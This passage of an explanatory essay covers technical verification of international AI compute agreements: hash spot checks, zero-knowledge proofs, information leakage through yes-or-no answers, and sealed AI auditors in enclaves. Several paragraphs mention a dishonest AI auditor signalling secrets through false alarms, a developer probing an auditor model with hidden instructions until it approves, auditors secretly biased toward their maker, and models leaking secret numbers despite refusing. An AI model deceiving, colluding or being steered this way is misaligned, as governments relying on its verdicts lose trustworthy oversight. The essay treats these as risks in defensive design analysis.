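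1. A glass splitter, which has no electronics, copies the light signals leaving the data centre. One copy goes to a computer that belongs to the reviewers.
2. That computer calculates a hash of each output and sends only the signed hashes out of the building. The developer calculates the same hashes, so it can check that the messages contain nothing else.
3. The developer stores the inputs on site for an agreed period.
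4. The reviewers choose some hashes to challenge. The developer sends the matching inputs and the model to a sealed room in the data centre, where each side has its own computer.
5. Both computers repeat the calculation. If the result produces the original hash and the work was within the rules, the reviewers' computer sends out a signed message confirming this.

The reviewers see the hashes, the verdicts and the developer's rough description of what each file contains. Each side trusts its own computers, but both must also trust the room's seals, cameras and walls, because the reviewers' machine inside it holds the whole model.

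Random checks can cover a lot of work. If a share x of the work is illicit, the probability that n checks all miss it is (1 − x)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when x is about 3/n, so 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the work is illicit.

For training, 1 percent may be far too much. One percent of a run of 6.2 × 10^26 operations is 6.2 × 10^24, about six times the largest run the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would normally allow. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations, the reviewers would need about 1,900 clean checks, assuming each covers an equal slice of the computation.

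The method also works less well for training than for inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer questions. An inference request has a clear input and output, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern software can reproduce the output exactly if the verifier knows a few details of the set-up. During training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, and most of that traffic never leaves the building. Checking one step might require using the whole data centre to repeat everything since the last saved copy of the model. *If you can't trust then verify* speculates that newer training methods could help, because they divide the work among groups of chips that communicate only occasionally. Reviewers could then repeat one group's work.

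*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that data-centre verification, including a facility that both sides have verified, is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In 2026, such verification still consists of designs and partial experiments. Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for hidden data centres to other methods.

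Someone would also have to decide what to do when a hash did not match. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) argues that cheating becomes more attractive if a developer can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and that an agreement will collapse if reviewers treat every bug as a violation. The paper cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. It recommends that both sides test the system for false alarms and agree in advance how much more the developer must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

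### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a sealed room. The developer first publishes hashes of its model and data so it cannot swap them later. Its computers then turn the calculation into a huge system of equations and produce a proof that the equations hold. In many schemes, a false calculation would break the equations at almost every point, so the reviewers can catch it by testing a few random points. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the secret values.

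The proof shows the reviewers that the stated calculation took place on the hashed files. They have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not the developer's chips or staff. The proof does not show that the developer described its data honestly or that it did no other training.

The main obstacle is how long the proofs take to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds to prove that one answer from a model with billions of parameters was computed correctly. If a proof takes 100 seconds and covers 1,000 tokens from a model with one billion parameters, or about 2 × 10^12 operations, 100,000 machines would need about 10,000 years to prove the whole of the American developer's run. This is a crude estimate, but faster hardware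 alone is unlikely to close the gap soon.

Proofs that take less computation cover less. Anchuri and colleagues open only a small random sample of the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and leaves the large model fixed. It also describes a proof that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation this proof needs does not grow with the length of training. It could help enforce a limit on a model's abilities, but it would not show how much computation went into the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design repeats calculations for now and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

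### How yes-or-no answers leak

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a reviewer who can choose the questions can combine many answers. Suppose the developer wants to hide its chips' utilisation, which is 40 percent. A reviewer asks whether it is above 50 percent (no), then above 25 percent (yes), then above 37.5 percent (yes). Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of the original, or about a tenth of a percentage point. That is about seven times more precise than the estimate a rival could make from a file that gave the total computation to two significant figures.

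If the agreement fixes a single threshold for everyone, the reviewer cannot search in this way. A spy may also learn almost nothing from the answer. If everybody is already 99 percent sure that a run is under the cap, the answer provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average.

A board could also limit the number of questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that examines private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session, far too little to copy a model. But 40 true-or-false answers could still narrow each of four secret numbers, such as the utilisation, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the expected test score, to 1/1,024 of its range. The limit would also have to cover all sessions and all reviewers from the same country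 combined, or China could divide a long list of questions among its reviewers.

The number of bits a check reveals also does not measure how useful they are to a rival. One answer about whether the developer has adopted a particular technique might help a rival more than ten answers about the developer's chips.

Limits on questions also hinder honest reviewers. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code, answering the first five broad questions, such as whether the code matched the paper, took 39 smaller ones. A reviewer who noticed something odd at that point would have had one question left. A board could keep a few questions in reserve for such cases and let the applicant see every question asked, but a determined spy would find a reason to use them.

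The verdict itself can secretly pass information to a developer's rival. In a comment on *Auditor in a box*, which describes a similar prototype, a reader imagines a dishonest AI auditor that raises a false alarm whenever it finds a certain training technique. The developer would win its appeal, but the rival would already know that the developer had used the technique.

### Separating the evidence from the secret

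Daley argues that AI monitoring needs what he calls "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore collateral information. The inspected country should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. In terms of the Coe–Vaynman model, this would let inspections detect cheating without making an attack more attractive.

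Some evidence suggests that engineers can do this for narrow tasks. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he cautions that this doesn't show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes searching for a leak, which can miss one, from proving a limit on leakage across every permitted prompt.

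Daley also describes a feedback loop. A country that fears what a rival could infer from its records shares fewer of them, which leaves the rival less sure that the country is complying. Better AI analysis can extract more evidence of cheating from the remaining records, but also more secrets. The inspected country then assumes the worst about what each record could reveal and shares even less, while the rival asks for more access. Political opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring.

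The loop is most plausible for rich data such as activity logs and power readings, where a more skilled analyst may find patterns that nobody expected. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, however good the analysis, though an analyst may combine it with other information. Countries worried about the loop therefore have reason to prefer a few narrow answers to large amounts of supposedly harmless data.

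Rivals could test such systems together before they negotiate a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research suits cooperation between rivals, and mention the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked on nuclear monitoring methods. They also warn that a partner could plant a hidden weakness in equipment the two build together. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring concepts behind the nuclear test ban, a pace far too slow for AI.

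### Checking facts and judging merit

All these tools check defined facts, such as whether a run stayed under a cap. An applicant for an exemption has already admitted that the run will exceed the usual cap. The board has to decide whether to allow it anyway, and it cannot decide that from proof of the run's exact size alone.

Signed logs, repeated calculations and zero-knowledge proofs check work that computers have already done, but the board must decide before training starts. These tools are therefore more useful for enforcing the conditions of an exemption than for deciding whether to grant one. The board could partly address this by approving a run in stages and testing the partly trained model before each new stage.

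Some of the board's questions could become fixed criteria:

| The board's question | A rule that a machine could check | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the run? | The total stays below the approved figure | Better methods that get more ability from the same computation |
| What is it for? | The data comes only from an approved collection, such as weather records | Other uses of a general model that needs varied data |
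| Is the method safe? | The code uses only approved techniques | The risks and benefits of a new technique |
| What will the model be able to do? | It scores below a set limit on agreed tests | Dangerous abilities that the tests do not cover |
| Is the benefit worth the risk? | None | The whole question |

Fixed criteria would work quite well for a weather model, because the data limits what the model can learn, but much less well for a language model that its developer says is for medical research. More generally, Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model meets a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Scher and Thiergart would ideally tie permission to a safety case, but they study limits on computation instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood. They add that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even perfectly secure tests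 might miss important properties.

Cryptography does not remove the need for outside judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims whose truth depends partly on a source outside the calculation, such as a measurement or an expert's opinion. It cites earlier work showing limits on how far a verifier can shorten the checking of such claims, even when nothing needs to be kept secret.

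### An AI reviewer in a sealed system

An AI model could make some of the judgements that fixed rules cannot. It would run in an enclave, a protected part of a computer meant to keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data inside. In *Auditor in a box*, both sides sign a plan that sets out the model, the questions and what may leave the enclave, which can be as little as one bit. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that people can examine a program beforehand and make it forget what it has read, which is an advantage over human inspectors.

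Rowstron tested an AI auditor on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking it five broad questions about each. He then repeated the test with the wrong paper attached to each set of code. The auditor correctly answered every time that the code did not match the wrong paper or support its results. The other three questions were about the code itself, such as whether it was production quality, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases, but requests for exemptions are likely to include many borderline cases too.

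The test did not fully show that the system is secure. Rowstron's computer lacked the hardware for a real enclave, so the experiment used a simulated one, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's Gemini model over the internet. *Auditor in a box* has run in a real enclave, but it is a basic prototype. Scher and Thiergart warn that the enclaves in existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

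Both governments would also have to trust the AI model used as the auditor. If it were public, the American developer could test hidden instructions on a copy until some made it approve the developer's request. Rowstron's system keeps a signed record of every file the auditor reads, which would help to prove this later, but by then the developer might already have trained its own model. If the auditor were secret, China could not check whether its maker had trained it to favour American requests. The reader who commented on *Auditor in a box* suggests using five models from five countries and releasing only the majority verdict. This would make it harder for one rigged model to decide a case or signal to its maker, though all five might miss the same things.

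The board would probably want reasons as well as a verdict, especially for a refusal, but written reasons could reveal secrets about the run. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave eight models secret numbers and asked for them directly 160 times. The models refused every time, but their ordinary answers contained information about the numbers. Rowstron's system avoids this by encrypting the auditor's reasoning so that only the developer can read it. On an AI board, China would then get only a one-word answer about an American run and could not judge whether the reasoning was sound.

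Human members might workably be shown the purpose, size and dates of a run, while the sealed AI answers agreed questions about the run's code and data. The members would then decide whether the benefits justified the remaining risk. Daley notes that no cryptographic protocol can determine how much risk Washington or Beijing should accept, and an AI reviewer could do so only if both governments agreed to let it.

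This arrangement would work worst for an important new training method, because the risk depends on the details the developer most wants to hide. The board would have to show the method to a few people, rely on the AI's assessment of it, or refuse the request.
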